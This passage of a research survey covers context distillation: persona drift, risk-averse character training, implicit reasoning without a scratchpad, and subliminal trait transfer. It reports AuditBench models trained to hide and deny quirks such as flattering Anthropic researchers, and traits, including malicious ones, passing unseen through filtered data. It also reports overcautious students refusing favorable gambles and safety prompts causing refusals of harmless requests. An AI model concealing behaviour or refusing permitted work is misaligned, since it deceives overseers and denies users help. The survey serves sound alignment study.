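Another measure of depth is how long a persona lasts in conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models given a persona only in the prompt drift back towards their ordinary behavior as a dialogue goes on. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSPD*, reduced this drift by removing most of the context in training. Their teacher model read a character profile of about 2,000 tokens, while the student read a summary of about 100 tokens and wrote the dialogue. Between the 10th and the 60th turn, the student's consistency with the profile fell from 88.2 to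 83.0. The consistency of a model given ordinary fine-tuning on dialogues that used the full profile fell from 82.0 to 60.0.

Xu and colleagues also divided each model's score with the summary by its score with the full profile, which gave 0.86 for distillation and 0.71 for fine-tuning. This ratio doesn't measure how much of the gap training closed, because it doesn't subtract the model's performance before training. A model that ignored the profile altogether would score 1. The student also still had the summary at test time, so it had learned to use a short description better, which is less than having the character by default.

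### Quirks copied from a prompted model

For research on detecting hidden behavior, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 quirks. Some quirks, such as flattery, appear in most answers. Others depend on the situation, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

For half of the models, they used what they call transcript distillation. They prompted a version of Claude without the usual safety training to play PRISM-4, an invented AI model with the quirk, and collected 3,000 conversations designed to bring the quirk out, including borderline cases where it should not appear. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations with Claude and fine-tuned Llama on the whole set. They trained the other half on invented documents describing PRISM-4's behavior.

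Across 50 new scenarios per model, all 56 models showed their quirk more often than untrained Llama did, even after further training that taught them not to admit to it. The size of the effect varied between quirks, and the paper plots the rates without listing them. Because the teacher was Claude and the student was Llama, there is no prompted score for the same model, so we can't compute how much of the gap between prompted and unprompted behavior the training closed. The test was also fairly easy, because the same automated pipeline designed the training and test scenarios. The test's system prompt didn't mention the quirk, but it did tell each model that it was PRISM-4, so the results don't show whether plain Llama would have behaved the same way without that name in its prompt.

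Before any training against confessions, the models that had learned from documents often admitted their quirk when questioned, but most of those that had learned from transcripts did not do so reliably. Claude's prompt had ordered it to deny having a quirk, so Llama may have learned the denial from the transcripts along with the quirk. Or a model trained only on examples may have no description of its quirk to repeat.

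### A character with a number attached

Most personas are too vague for anyone to say exactly what a faithful student should do. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) chose risk aversion, a disposition that has a formula, because of its possible use in safety. An AI agent with bad goals might gamble on a small chance of seizing vast resources, but if it disliked risk enough, people could pay it a modest, certain amount to cooperate instead.

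The disposition is constant absolute risk aversion. An agent that has it values a gain of *x* dollars at

*u*(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*),

where α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. Dhoot and colleagues use α = 0.01 per dollar. The certainty equivalent of a gamble *X* is the guaranteed sum that the agent considers equally good:

CE(*X*) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−α*X*)].

For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the expectation is 0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 ≈ 38. The agent would therefore give up the flip for $39 but not for $37. A risk-neutral agent would want at least $50.

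The difference grows quickly with the stakes. A coin flip for a million dollars is worth −100 × ln 0.5 ≈ $69 to this agent, because any gain beyond a few hundred dollars adds almost nothing to *u*. But the agent should still choose a 75 percent chance of $600 over a sure $5, because that gamble is worth about $138 to it. A student has to learn both to place little value on very large prizes and to take favorable gambles like the second one.

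The constitutions describe the agent in 8 to 13 first-person statements, which include the formula and the value of α. The twelve versions differ in how many worked examples they contain (zero, two or four), whether they list values along the utility curve, and whether they phrase the main statements as facts about the agent or as procedures. The researchers trained each model by on-policy context distillation with reverse KL, using a frozen copy of the model as its teacher. Training ran for 500 steps of 128 answers each, without rewards or labeled examples. The researchers didn't train a context-kept copy, which would have had nothing to learn, as in the French example.

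The 960 training questions were open-ended, for example whether to take a better-paid but less secure job. The main test asked models to choose among gambles with numerical probabilities, a format that none of the training questions used. One test question offers an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 if the chosen gamble fails. A risk-neutral agent would take the second gamble, while the agent described in the constitution would take the first. The table gives the percentage of such questions, at medium, high and astronomical stakes, on which each model made the same choice as the constitution's agent would. The averages over the twelve constitutions and the gaps closed are calculated from the published scores.

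| Model | Unprompted | Teachers (average) | Students (average) | Gap closed (average) | Best student | Gap closed (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | 85.1 | 48.7 | 0.11 | 53.7 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 | 87.0 | 32.2 | 0.20 | 39.3 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 | 85.7 | 77.2 | 0.89 | 85.6 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 86.5 | 68.6 | 0.75 | 90.5 | 1.04 |

All four models followed the constitution about equally well when it was in the prompt. Without it, the Gemma students kept most of its effect and the Qwen students kept little. The method and training questions were the same for all four, so removing the context from training is not enough to make a behavior the default.

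Results from control constitutions confirm that the constitution's content mattered. Students distilled from a risk-seeking constitution ended with scores below 4 percent on both Gemma models. Students distilled from a constitution for an unrelated character, the caretaker of a small-town mineral collection, ended between 19 and 22 percent on every model except Qwen3.5-9B, where the score stayed at its starting level.

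Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model in three ways on low-stakes examples in the test's own menu format. The best of these three methods beat the best character-trained student on both Qwen models, by 15 and 4 percentage points. It lost on both Gemma models, by 20 and 2 points.

### Why Gemma and Qwen came apart

The two families also differ in timing. The best Gemma-4-12B student scored 19 percent after 2 million tokens of its own writing, 20 percent after 4 million, and 83 percent by 8 million. The best Gemma-4-31B student scored 21 percent at 2 million, 31 percent at 4 million, and 86 percent at 10 million. The best Qwen3.5-9B student peaked at 59 percent after 1 million tokens, then fell to 54 percent. A comparison that stopped at 2 million tokens would have favored the Qwen model, the smallest of the three.

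Under reverse KL, models normally learn rare behavior slowly at first, and the Gemma models rarely made the risk-averse choice at the start of training. But Qwen3.8-27B made it almost as rarely at the start, and its rate never rose.

The larger Qwen student matched its teachers well on the open-ended training questions but behaved quite differently from them on the menus. At the end of training, its answers to those questions differed from its teachers' by 0.011 to 0.016 nats per token, compared with 0.021 to 0.025 for Gemma-4-31B. The paper gives only the final values, so the Qwen student may have started closer to its teachers. Training also changed fewer parts of the Qwen models, because the adapters (small sets of added weights) skipped many of their attention layers.

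The altered versions of the test make the results even harder to interpret. In four of them, the risky choice is presented as part of a larger task, through a software tool, with probabilities in words, or as a budget to divide. In a fifth, the gamble is favorable, so the right answer is to take it. The table shows the percentage of right answers for the best constitution on each model.

| Model | Unprompted, four altered formats | Teacher | Student | Favorable gambles, teacher | Favorable gambles, student |
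|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.3 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.1 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 100 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 47.2 | 73.3 | 77.2 | 57.8 | 59.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.6 | 84.5 | 75.0 | 100 | 0 |

Here the Qwen students score higher than their teachers and than every model trained on the menus. Their leads over the teachers are small for a test of 268 questions and a single training run, but the gap between these scores and their scores on the menus is far too large to be chance.

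A likely reason is the system prompt. On the menus, it instructed all models to think briefly, not to explain their calculations and to return only the label of their choice. The altered tests had no such instructions. When dividing a budget, the smaller Qwen student typically wrote about 3,900 tokens, up from 371 before training, and the larger one about 2,450, up from 735. The constitution instructs the agent to write out the calculation before choosing, and the Qwen students seem to have learned that habit well. If their risk aversion depends on the written calculation, an instruction to be brief would remove most of it. Running the menus again without that instruction would test this.

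Gemma-4-31B has the opposite problem, excessive caution. Before training, it typically put the whole budget into the gamble, answering in about four tokens. Afterwards, it always put in nothing, answering in about two. It also refused every favorable gamble, although its teacher accepted them all. Results on a separate set of menus, whose wrong answers attract an overly cautious agent, also suggest that students became too cautious. The untrained model got 82 percent of these right and the teachers 91 to 97 percent, while all twelve students fell below 82. The safer option is always right on the main test, so blanket caution gets a perfect score there. The gap closed of 1.04 therefore overstates how much of the character this student acquired, since it learned the aversion to risk but lost the part about not being timid.

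The students' risk aversion also depended on the resource at stake. The best Gemma-4-31B student made the risk-averse choice on 81 percent of questions about its own computing time, up from 23 percent, but its choices hardly changed when human lives or a user's money were at stake. The small change with a user's money may be correct, since the constitution limits the agent's caution to its own resources. The best Gemma-4-12B student did become more cautious with users' money, making the risk-averse choice on 57 percent of those questions, up from 23 percent.

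### "I am" works better than "Whenever"

Half of the constitutions open with a statement of identity: "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control." The other half rephrase this statement as a procedure that begins "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Students of the identity constitutions did better on all four models, by 4 to 6 percentage points on three of them and by 23 points on Gemma-4-31B (80 against 57 percent).

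The wording made no such difference to the teachers. Gemma-4-31B scored about 86.5 percent on the menus with either style of constitution in its prompt. Prompts that work equally well in context can therefore differ greatly in how well they distill.

Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a model can infer how to act in new situations from "I am risk-averse" because it describes the speaker's character, whereas "Whenever X, I do Y" ties the conduct to X. But the student never sees either sentence, so the wording can affect it only through the teacher's answers. Many training questions are about someone else's career or a company's shipments. A procedure for the agent's own resources may have little effect on answers to those questions, while a cautious character could affect all of them. Comparing how teachers given each kind of sentence answer the training questions would show whether this is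 right.

Longer descriptions didn't reliably raise the students' scores. Worked examples usually lowered them, most clearly on the Gemma models. Listing points on the utility curve raised the average score by 11 points on Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 6 on Gemma-4-12B.

Wording also affected how the students described themselves. When asked whether it would say things like "I prefer investing money in less risky financial investments", the untrained Qwen3.8-27B gave the risk-averse answer 53 percent of the time. Its students averaged 95 percent with the identity wording and 66 percent with the procedural one. But the identity-wording students made the risk-averse choice on only 34 percent of the menu questions, so their self-descriptions overstated how risk-averse their choices were.

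### An appetite for immediate reward

The most consistent side effect was a stronger preference for smaller, sooner rewards over larger, later ones. Nothing in the constitutions calls for this. The table gives the percentage of questions about this choice on which a model preferred the immediate reward, again with averages over the twelve students.

| Model | Untrained | Risk-averse students | Unrelated-character student |
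|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55 | 68 | 63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33 | 72 | 53 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25 | 43 | 28 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7 | 26 | 6 |

Taking a smaller reward immediately is like taking the safe option in a gamble, which may be why the two preferences moved together. On the Gemma models, the rise evidently came from the constitution's content. On the Qwen models, the mineral collector's student showed about half the rise, so part of it may have little to do with risk.

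Other changes were smaller or less consistent. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 points of the original on average. Power-seeking scores changed modestly, and self-preservation scores rose for some models and fell for others. The Qwen students' preferences between unrelated things, such as places and objects, weakened, but the control constitutions had the same effect. In puzzles where an agent's choice is evidence about what others have already predicted or done, the students became somewhat less inclined to treat it as evidence.

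*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) describes permanent behavioral drift as the drawback of context distillation. Its remedy is to distill expert personas into a part of the model that a gate switches on only for certain requests, so they never become default behavior.

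## Does reasoning from a scratchpad become an ability without one?

Models can sometimes learn to reason without a scratchpad. Small models have learned to add and multiply long numbers without writing out any steps, but the same kinds of training have recovered much less of the benefit of written steps on word problems. A scratchpad is the hardest context to remove because the model uses it to carry out computation, which it must otherwise do some other way. A principle or persona mostly changes which answer the model prefers among those it could already write. In the French example, the model already knew French before the training but rarely used it.

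A transformer, the design behind all the models in this section, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the one below. A model with *L* layers can therefore perform at most *L* sequential steps before it chooses its next token. Each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so writing *m* tokens of working before an answer raises the limit to (*m* + 1) × *L* steps. GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers, writes about 75 tokens of working to multiply two five-digit numbers. This allows up to 76 × 24 = 1,824 sequential steps before the first digit of its answer, compared with 24 without the working.

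Deliberative alignment avoids this limit, because its students lose the rules but go on writing out their reasoning.

### One addition, with and without the working

Snell and colleagues tried to remove the scratchpad entirely. Here is one sum in their setup, with invented wording for the prompts:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Add step by step: 2847 + 5396" | "Add: 2847 + 5396" |
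| Output | "7 + 6 = 13, write 3, carry 1. 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, write 4, carry 1. 8 + 3 + 1 = 12, write 2, carry 1. 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. Answer: 8243" | "8243" |

The extractor keeps only the answer, "8243", from the teacher's output, and training raises the probability of "8243" after the student's prompt. The student's training data doesn't include the carries. If the student writes the answer from left to right, it also has to work out every carry before writing the first digit. For instance, 44,444,444 + 55,555,555 is 99,999,999, but adding 1 to either number changes all eight digits of the sum and adds a ninth.

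The teacher was T5-small, a very small model that had first trained on 500 worked additions. It got 93 percent of eight-digit sums right with its scratchpad. The student's accuracy without a scratchpad rose from 0 to 94.7 percent, which is about 1.02 times the original gap between student and teacher. Two other ways of using the same amount of training data did worse. A model trained first to write scratchpads and then to answer directly reached 72 percent, and one trained to do both at the same time reached 61 percent.

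This 2022 result shows that a small network can learn long addition within its limited number of steps, but it doesn't show that the student learned the teacher's method. The student's training targets contained only sums, which a calculator could have supplied without errors. The scratchpad helped by making the teacher's answers correct, and the student had to find its own way of adding.

Snell and colleagues also distilled addition into a much larger model with 11 billion parameters, mixing in many ordinary instructions so that it wouldn't forget how to follow them. This model learned addition far less well than T5-small had, and its accuracy on direct eight-digit addition rose only from 1 to 17 percent. Some of the skill still carried over to questions with a different form. On simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have altogether, accuracy rose from 17 to 30 percent.

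### Multiplication, a few tokens at a time

Multiplication is harder to do without writing out the steps. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tried to give the student more than the answers to learn from. They recorded the teacher's hidden states, the numbers inside the network, as it wrote out its working. They took one state from each layer, moving to later steps of the working at higher layers. A second network, the emulator, learned to predict these states from the question, and the student learned to answer from the emulator's predictions. The aim was to make reasoning run "vertically" through the layers instead of "horizontally" along the text.

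With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, got 97 percent of four-digit multiplications right but only 10 percent of five-digit ones. GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers, got 96 percent of both right. The limit on steps seems to explain this difference, though the medium model is also larger in other ways.

A simpler method soon showed that 12 layers had been enough. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, began with a model trained to write its working in full, then removed the working gradually during further training, starting with the earliest tokens. At stage *t* the loss was

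−log *P*(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*),

where *x* is the question, *y* the answer, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ the tokens of working, and *s* the number removed so far. In the end *s* reaches *m*, and the model has to go straight from question to answer.

The table compares the two methods against models trained only on questions and answers. All figures except the last column are percentages. The gap closed here is measured from the directly trained model, which is stricter than measuring from an untrained model.

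| Task and model | Method | Direct training | After distillation | With written steps | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | Emulator | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | Gradual removal | 1 | 95 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | Gradual removal | 0 | 99 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Math word problems, GPT-2 Medium | Emulator | 17 | 22 | 44 | 0.19 |
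| Math word problems, GPT-2 Medium | Gradual removal | 17 | 35 | 44 | 0.67 |
| Math word problems, Phi-3 3.8B | Gradual removal | 28 | 31 | 74 | 0.07 |
| Math word problems, Mistral 7B | Gradual removal | 38 | 51 | 68 | 0.43 |

The five-digit results for GPT-2 Small are the most informative for the explaining-away account. When the working is in the input, the answer is almost certain, so training on it teaches the model almost nothing. When the working is removed, a model that guesses each digit of a ten-digit product has a loss of 10 × log 10, or about 23 nats. The account correctly predicts strong pressure to learn in the second case. But after direct training on 808,000 examples, the model was right only 1 percent of the time. Gradual removal brought the same network to 95 percent, so the network could do the task, and direct training failed to find the solution despite the strong pressure.

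Gradual removal worked because each stage left most of the working in place to help predict the answer, so the model only had to make up for the few tokens just removed. Accuracy on seven-digit multiplication was lower when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8, and when they removed the working from the end instead of the beginning.

Even with gradual removal, GPT-2 Small could not do 11-digit multiplication without any written steps, but with some of them removed it kept an accuracy above 70 percent at four times the original speed. It is unclear whether 12 layers are too few for this task or training failed again. GPT-2 Small also had more trouble with word problems than with multiplication of up to nine digits. It solved 30 percent of the word problems after gradual removal, compared with 41 percent with written steps. One likely reason is that long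 multiplication follows the same procedure every time, whereas each word problem needs a different sequence of steps.

Some intermediate text rewrites the question rather than holding computation of this kind. Before answering, a model may restate a question more clearly or copy it without a misleading opinion the user included. Llama-2-70B-chat learned to answer without such steps, with little or no loss in quality on several tasks, but its chain of thought for grade-school math did not distill well.

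Later research on implicit reasoning has often replaced the written scratchpad with a series of hidden states that the model computes before it answers. Such a model no longer needs a readable scratchpad, but it still needs the additional computation. *SIM-CoT* (2025) reports more stable training from supervising each hidden step separately, whereas earlier methods supervised only the answer or the whole sequence.

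### How much of a current model's reasoning can be hidden?

Reasoning models now write thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes removing this text more attractive and more difficult. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) varied how much reasoning text the teacher could see and the student could not. They used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that opens a separate block for reasoning. The teacher had thinking switched on and could read the question and a reasoning trace it had written earlier, with the last 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100 percent of the trace hidden. The student had thinking switched off and saw only the question. Training was on-policy with reverse KL.

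On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen3-4B scored 86 percent with thinking off and 94 percent with it on. Training with the whole trace hidden brought the student to about 92 percent, closing three quarters of the gap. The student used about 290 tokens, an eighth of the teacher's 2,300 but slightly more than the 260 it used before training. It no longer wrote a thinking block, but it still showed its work in the answer, which had room for all the steps an easy problem needs.

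Hiding more of the trace lowered scores more on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model with 30 percent of the trace hidden scored about 55 percent, close to its teacher, while the versions with more hidden scored lower.

In graph coloring, the task is to assign colors to the points of a network so that no two connected points share one. The answer is just a list of colors, which leaves the model less room to work through the problem there. Qwen3-4B solved 29 percent of these problems with thinking off, using about 1,500 tokens, and 92 percent with thinking on, using about 6,000. The table shows how it did after training, with thinking off. "Fine-tuning" means ordinary training on the visible rest of the teacher's trace and its solution. The harder graphs need six colors, while those used in training need three or four.

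| Trace hidden | On-policy accuracy | Tokens | Fine-tuning accuracy | Tokens | Harder graphs, on-policy | Harder graphs, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 6,369 | 95.4 | 5,433 | 46.7 | 55.9 |
| 30% | 95.8 | 4,112 | 94.1 | 4,211 | 71.1 | 58.5 |
| 50% | 97.0 | 3,772 | 95.1 | 3,431 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| 70% | 97.5 | 3,274 | 94.2 | 2,631 | 79.5 | 52.7 |
| 100% | 11.5 | 68 | 88.7 | 68 | 10.5 | 11.4 |

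Up to 70 percent of the trace could be hidden without any loss. On the harder graphs, the on-policy students far outperformed the original thinking model, which scored 45 percent. The students' remaining reasoning often reads as if it begins in the middle. When the entire trace was hidden, on-policy accuracy fell to 11.5 percent, well below the student's starting accuracy.

In Kalwar and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a student trained only on the teacher's final answers solved 88.7 percent of new graph-coloring problems like those in training, using only 68 tokens. The network can therefore solve most of these problems without writing out its reasoning, so their conclusion that a model can't fully internalize that reasoning is too strong. But what the student learned was narrow. It solved 11.4 percent of the harder graphs and none of the GSM8K problems, on which it wrote until it ran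 out of tokens.

The on-policy failure may be due in large part to reverse KL, which only weakly reinforces outputs the student rarely writes, and with thinking off the student rarely wrote a valid coloring. The student did learn to be as brief as the teacher, which goes straight to the answer because it has just read a complete chain of reasoning. As a result, the student stopped writing the 1,500 tokens of working that had let it score 29 percent.

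### Removing a worked solution

In another version of the method, the student still writes out its reasoning, and the context removed from its prompt is a worked solution. This avoids much of the problem with computation, because the student can still reason over many tokens before it answers. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a math problem and a correct worked solution, then asked it to solve the problem in its own way. The student saw only the problem and wrote up to 1,024 tokens for the teacher to score. Training used forward KL. It capped how much each possible token could contribute to the loss, because connecting words had been dominating it at the expense of the mathematics.

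Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result. The table gives average accuracy on the same three competitions, with thinking on and up to about 38,000 tokens per answer.

| Model | Zhao: before | After 100 steps | Best checkpoint | Kaur: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 42.5 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 30.8 |
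| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 57.8 |

Two more thinking models in the second study lost accuracy, by 3.7 and 0.8 points. The best-checkpoint results in the first study overstate the gains, because Zhao and colleagues picked that checkpoint by its test score and each competition has only 30 problems. At the end of training, the 4B model had hardly improved.

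Much of the disagreement comes from whether the student's thinking was on during training. Zhao and colleagues switched it off for training and back on for the test, while Kaur and colleagues left it on throughout. When Kaur and colleagues also switched it off for training, Qwen3-4B stayed at 59.0 percent instead of falling to 53.2. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), which shares several authors with that study, reports the same contrast on the same model, which lost 8 to 11 points when trained with thinking on.

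In at least one comparison, the damage came from giving the teacher the solution. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.2 to 39.2 percent when it learned from a Qwen3-8B teacher given only the problem, but fell to 35.0 percent when the same teacher was also given the solution. Giving the teacher just the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

The losses appeared when models had room to think for a long time. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, but they gained less from a longer limit. The teachers had the solution in their prompt, so they could write much shorter answers and remain accurate. Their students learned to write shorter answers too, but didn't have the solution.

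Kaur and colleagues traced the effect to moments when a model might change course. A teacher that has read the solution has little need to reconsider, so it assigns a low probability to words like "wait" and "but". In one trace that went on to reach the right answer, the teacher gave "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. Training with such a teacher cut Qwen3-1.7B's use of "wait" from 3.9 to 2.5 times per thousand tokens, while training with the teacher that saw only the problem left it at 3.8. The researchers don't claim that this caused the drop in accuracy, but reconsidering is useful to a model that doesn't already know the answer.

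### Was it the solution that helped?

Even where accuracy rises, showing the teacher the solution may not be the reason. Zhao and colleagues did not include a run in which the teacher saw only the problem. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) added that control and divided the question into four parts: whether the teacher can use the solution, whether its token probabilities then favor good reasoning, whether the student learns from them, and whether the student applies what it learned when it works alone. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

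The teacher could use the solution. On problems that the 4B model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, it scored 1 percent without the solution and 64 percent with it. A solution to a different problem made almost no difference. With the solution, the teacher was also better at finishing a student's attempt that already contained an error. But when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, teachers with the solution caught only 13 to 25.5 percent of the flawed ones. They seem to have recovered by following the solution, without necessarily noticing the error.

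The teachers' token probabilities were also a poor guide. In most settings, a teacher's disagreement with a piece of reasoning was little better than chance at identifying whether the reasoning was wrong. When Qiu and Agarwal used the teacher to choose among possible next passages, the outcome reliably improved only for the smallest model, and only on one of two datasets.

The largest gains came from the teacher's thinking mode, when a teacher with thinking on trained a student that had thinking off in both training and testing. After 100 steps in this setup, students whose teacher had seen only the problem scored higher than those whose teacher had also seen the solution, by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. At 1.7B the lead was 1.4 points, which could be chance. After longer training on selected problems, the 4B and 8B students of problem-only teachers had gained 16 to 23 points on new competition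 problems, compared with 6 to 11 points for students whose teachers had also seen the solution.

Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage but don't establish its mechanism. The student probably learns to reason at length in its visible answer, which it can still do with the thinking block switched off. Kalwar and colleagues' graph-coloring experiment fits this explanation when the teacher differs from the student only in having thinking on. As that student's accuracy rose from 29 to 92 percent, its answers grew from about 1,500 tokens to 6,369. This is still context distillation, with the thinking setting as the context, but the student learned to use a scratchpad by default.

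Further training on problems the student had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking off raised its success rate on them to only 3 to 7 percent in that mode. The same trained models solved 62 to 78 percent with thinking on. The problem sets were small and allowed at most about 30 weight updates, so longer training might do better.

These results don't rule out the gains that Zhao and colleagues reported, which came from tests with thinking on. In that condition, Qiu and Agarwal found only small and inconsistent differences between the two kinds of teacher, so the solution, which was supposed to be the source of the improvement, added little that they could detect. With thinking off, the solution gave a lead of 1 to 2 points after 20 steps, but this had reversed by step 100. Choosing the best checkpoint during training could therefore make a solution look more useful than it is by the end.

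In a pilot with the 4B and 8B models, learning to predict a good correction also differed from learning to make one. Students trained on verified repairs of their own errors assigned higher probability to similar repairs on new problems, but when they had to continue from an error themselves, they did worse than students with the standard training. The pilot had only 20 to 25 test problems per model, and the untrained models already solved most of them.

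The clearest test of the explaining-away account is the case where teacher and student both have thinking on. If neither sees the solution, training changes nothing, as in the French example, so any change must come from showing the solution only to the teacher. Doing so improved results on the training problems by 2.8 to 7.4 points after 16 passes through them. But much of what the student learned was of no use without the solution. In the standard run, which went through a larger set of problems once, accuracy on new competition problems ended 1.9 to 3.6 points lower than before training.

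Qiu and Agarwal then changed the target in a variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts whatever the teacher would predict from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model's own predictions. Trained this way, the same three models finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above where they started.

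## What else moves into the defaults?

A student can learn more from a prompted teacher than the behavior the prompt was meant to produce. The risk-averse students also came to prefer immediate rewards, and Meta limited its use of a safety prompt because it could make Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. In those cases, the unwanted change may have been visible in the teacher's answers. In other experiments, researchers removed every sign of the prompted behavior they could find from the answers, and the student still acquired it.

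### A fondness for owls, learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told GPT-4.1 nano in a system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They kept only answers that contained at most ten whole numbers between 0 and 999 and no words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these answers, with the system prompt removed. When asked for its favorite animal, the model said "owl" 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers generated without the owl prompt had no such effect.

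Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. The procedure is context distillation. No training question was about animals, yet the student learned which animal to like. One would instead expect a student to miss any part of a prompt that the training questions never bring out, like the ban on legal advice in the earlier example. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that such a student also mentions owls in its answers to everyday questions. One way to test for this is to ask for a short story and see whether the favored animal turns up.

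The effect usually disappears when teacher and student are different models. Training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not make it prefer the teacher's favorite animal. Traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently started from the same weights. The failure across different models suggests that the signal depends on how a particular set of weights links owls to numbers, rather than on a coded message about owls that any capable model might be able to read.

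A short calculation shows how this could work. Let **v** be a small change in the weights that would have about the same effect as the prompt, and let *J* be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the model's predictions about numbers. The teacher's predictions then differ from the student's by *J***v**. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent with learning rate η, its first step is

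Δθ = η *J*ᵀ*J***v**,

and the overlap between this step and **v** is

**v** · Δθ = η ‖*J***v**‖² ≥ 0.

The step can't point away from **v**, whatever the training questions are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for a teacher whose weights had changed through a small amount of training. A prompted teacher's weights haven't changed, so the argument also needs the assumption that some small change of weights would imitate the prompt. The guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

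The overlap could still be tiny, but an invented model with two weights shows why it doesn't have to be. Weight *a* controls fondness for owls, and *b* controls something else. The model scores one number as 0.1*a* + *b* and another as 0.1*a* − *b*. The owl prompt acts like raising *a* by 1, so it raises both scores by 0.1. A student trained to match only the first score would mostly adjust *b*, raising it by about 0.1 and *a* by only 0.01. But a student trained to match both scores must raise *a* by the full 1 and leave *b* unchanged. With enough different outputs to match, the change that fits them all is a change in the trait itself. In another model, where the two scores were −0.1*a* + *b* and −0.1*a* − *b*, training to raise both scores by 0.1 would lower *a* and reduce the model's fondness for owls.

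Researchers also study this in a much smaller network, which they train to recognize handwritten digits and give extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights learns to match only those extra outputs. It never sees a label but still learns something about digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) compares five kinds of training image for such a student, including real digits, random noise and uniform gray. The paper also describes a version of the owl experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, told that it loves cats, continues 15,000 number sequences, and a student trains on the results. A control student trains in the same way on numbers from a teacher without that prompt, so training on numbers can't by itself explain a difference between the two students.

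Subliminal learning is consistent with the explaining-away account. The owl prompt slightly changes how likely the model is to produce each number, and removing the prompt from training leaves those small differences to be learned. If the prompt were kept, there would be nothing to learn, as in the French example. In line with this, Tan and colleagues list subliminal learning among the cases in which an inoculation prompt reduced the transfer of a trait.

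### How hidden are the traces?

The differences are concentrated in a few places. For each token *t* of a training sequence *i*, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures a preference gap *g*ᵢₜ, which compares how likely the token is under prompts that ask for the trait and under neutral prompts. The five tokens with the largest gaps account for a share

(sum of the five largest |*g*ᵢₜ|) ÷ Σₜ |*g*ᵢₜ|

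of the sequence's total. This share averaged 67 percent in about 7,300 sequences from an owl-loving Qwen teacher, and 71 percent in a similar number from a teacher prompted to give malicious responses. Earlier work had found that training only on tokens where differently biased teachers would choose differently preserves the transfer, and that leaving those tokens out weakens it.

This suggests a filter, but it is hard to use because finding the telling tokens requires knowing what a teacher with another bias would have written. A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can't easily construct that teacher. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compared this approach with methods that estimate how much each training example contributes to the trait. Picking out the telling tokens worked best for most animals and models. The other methods traced much of the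 effect to as little as 10 percent of the data for some combinations of model and animal, but failed for others.

Number sequences are an extreme case, since most training data consist of ordinary sentences. In another experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a prompt gives the teacher a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and the teacher answers everyday instructions. Even after a filter removes every mention of Britain from the answers, their word choice can still be slanted. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for that slant in filtered data. They converted the answers into numerical summaries of their meaning, subtracted the summaries of clean answers, and checked which topic in a large vocabulary was closest to the remainder.

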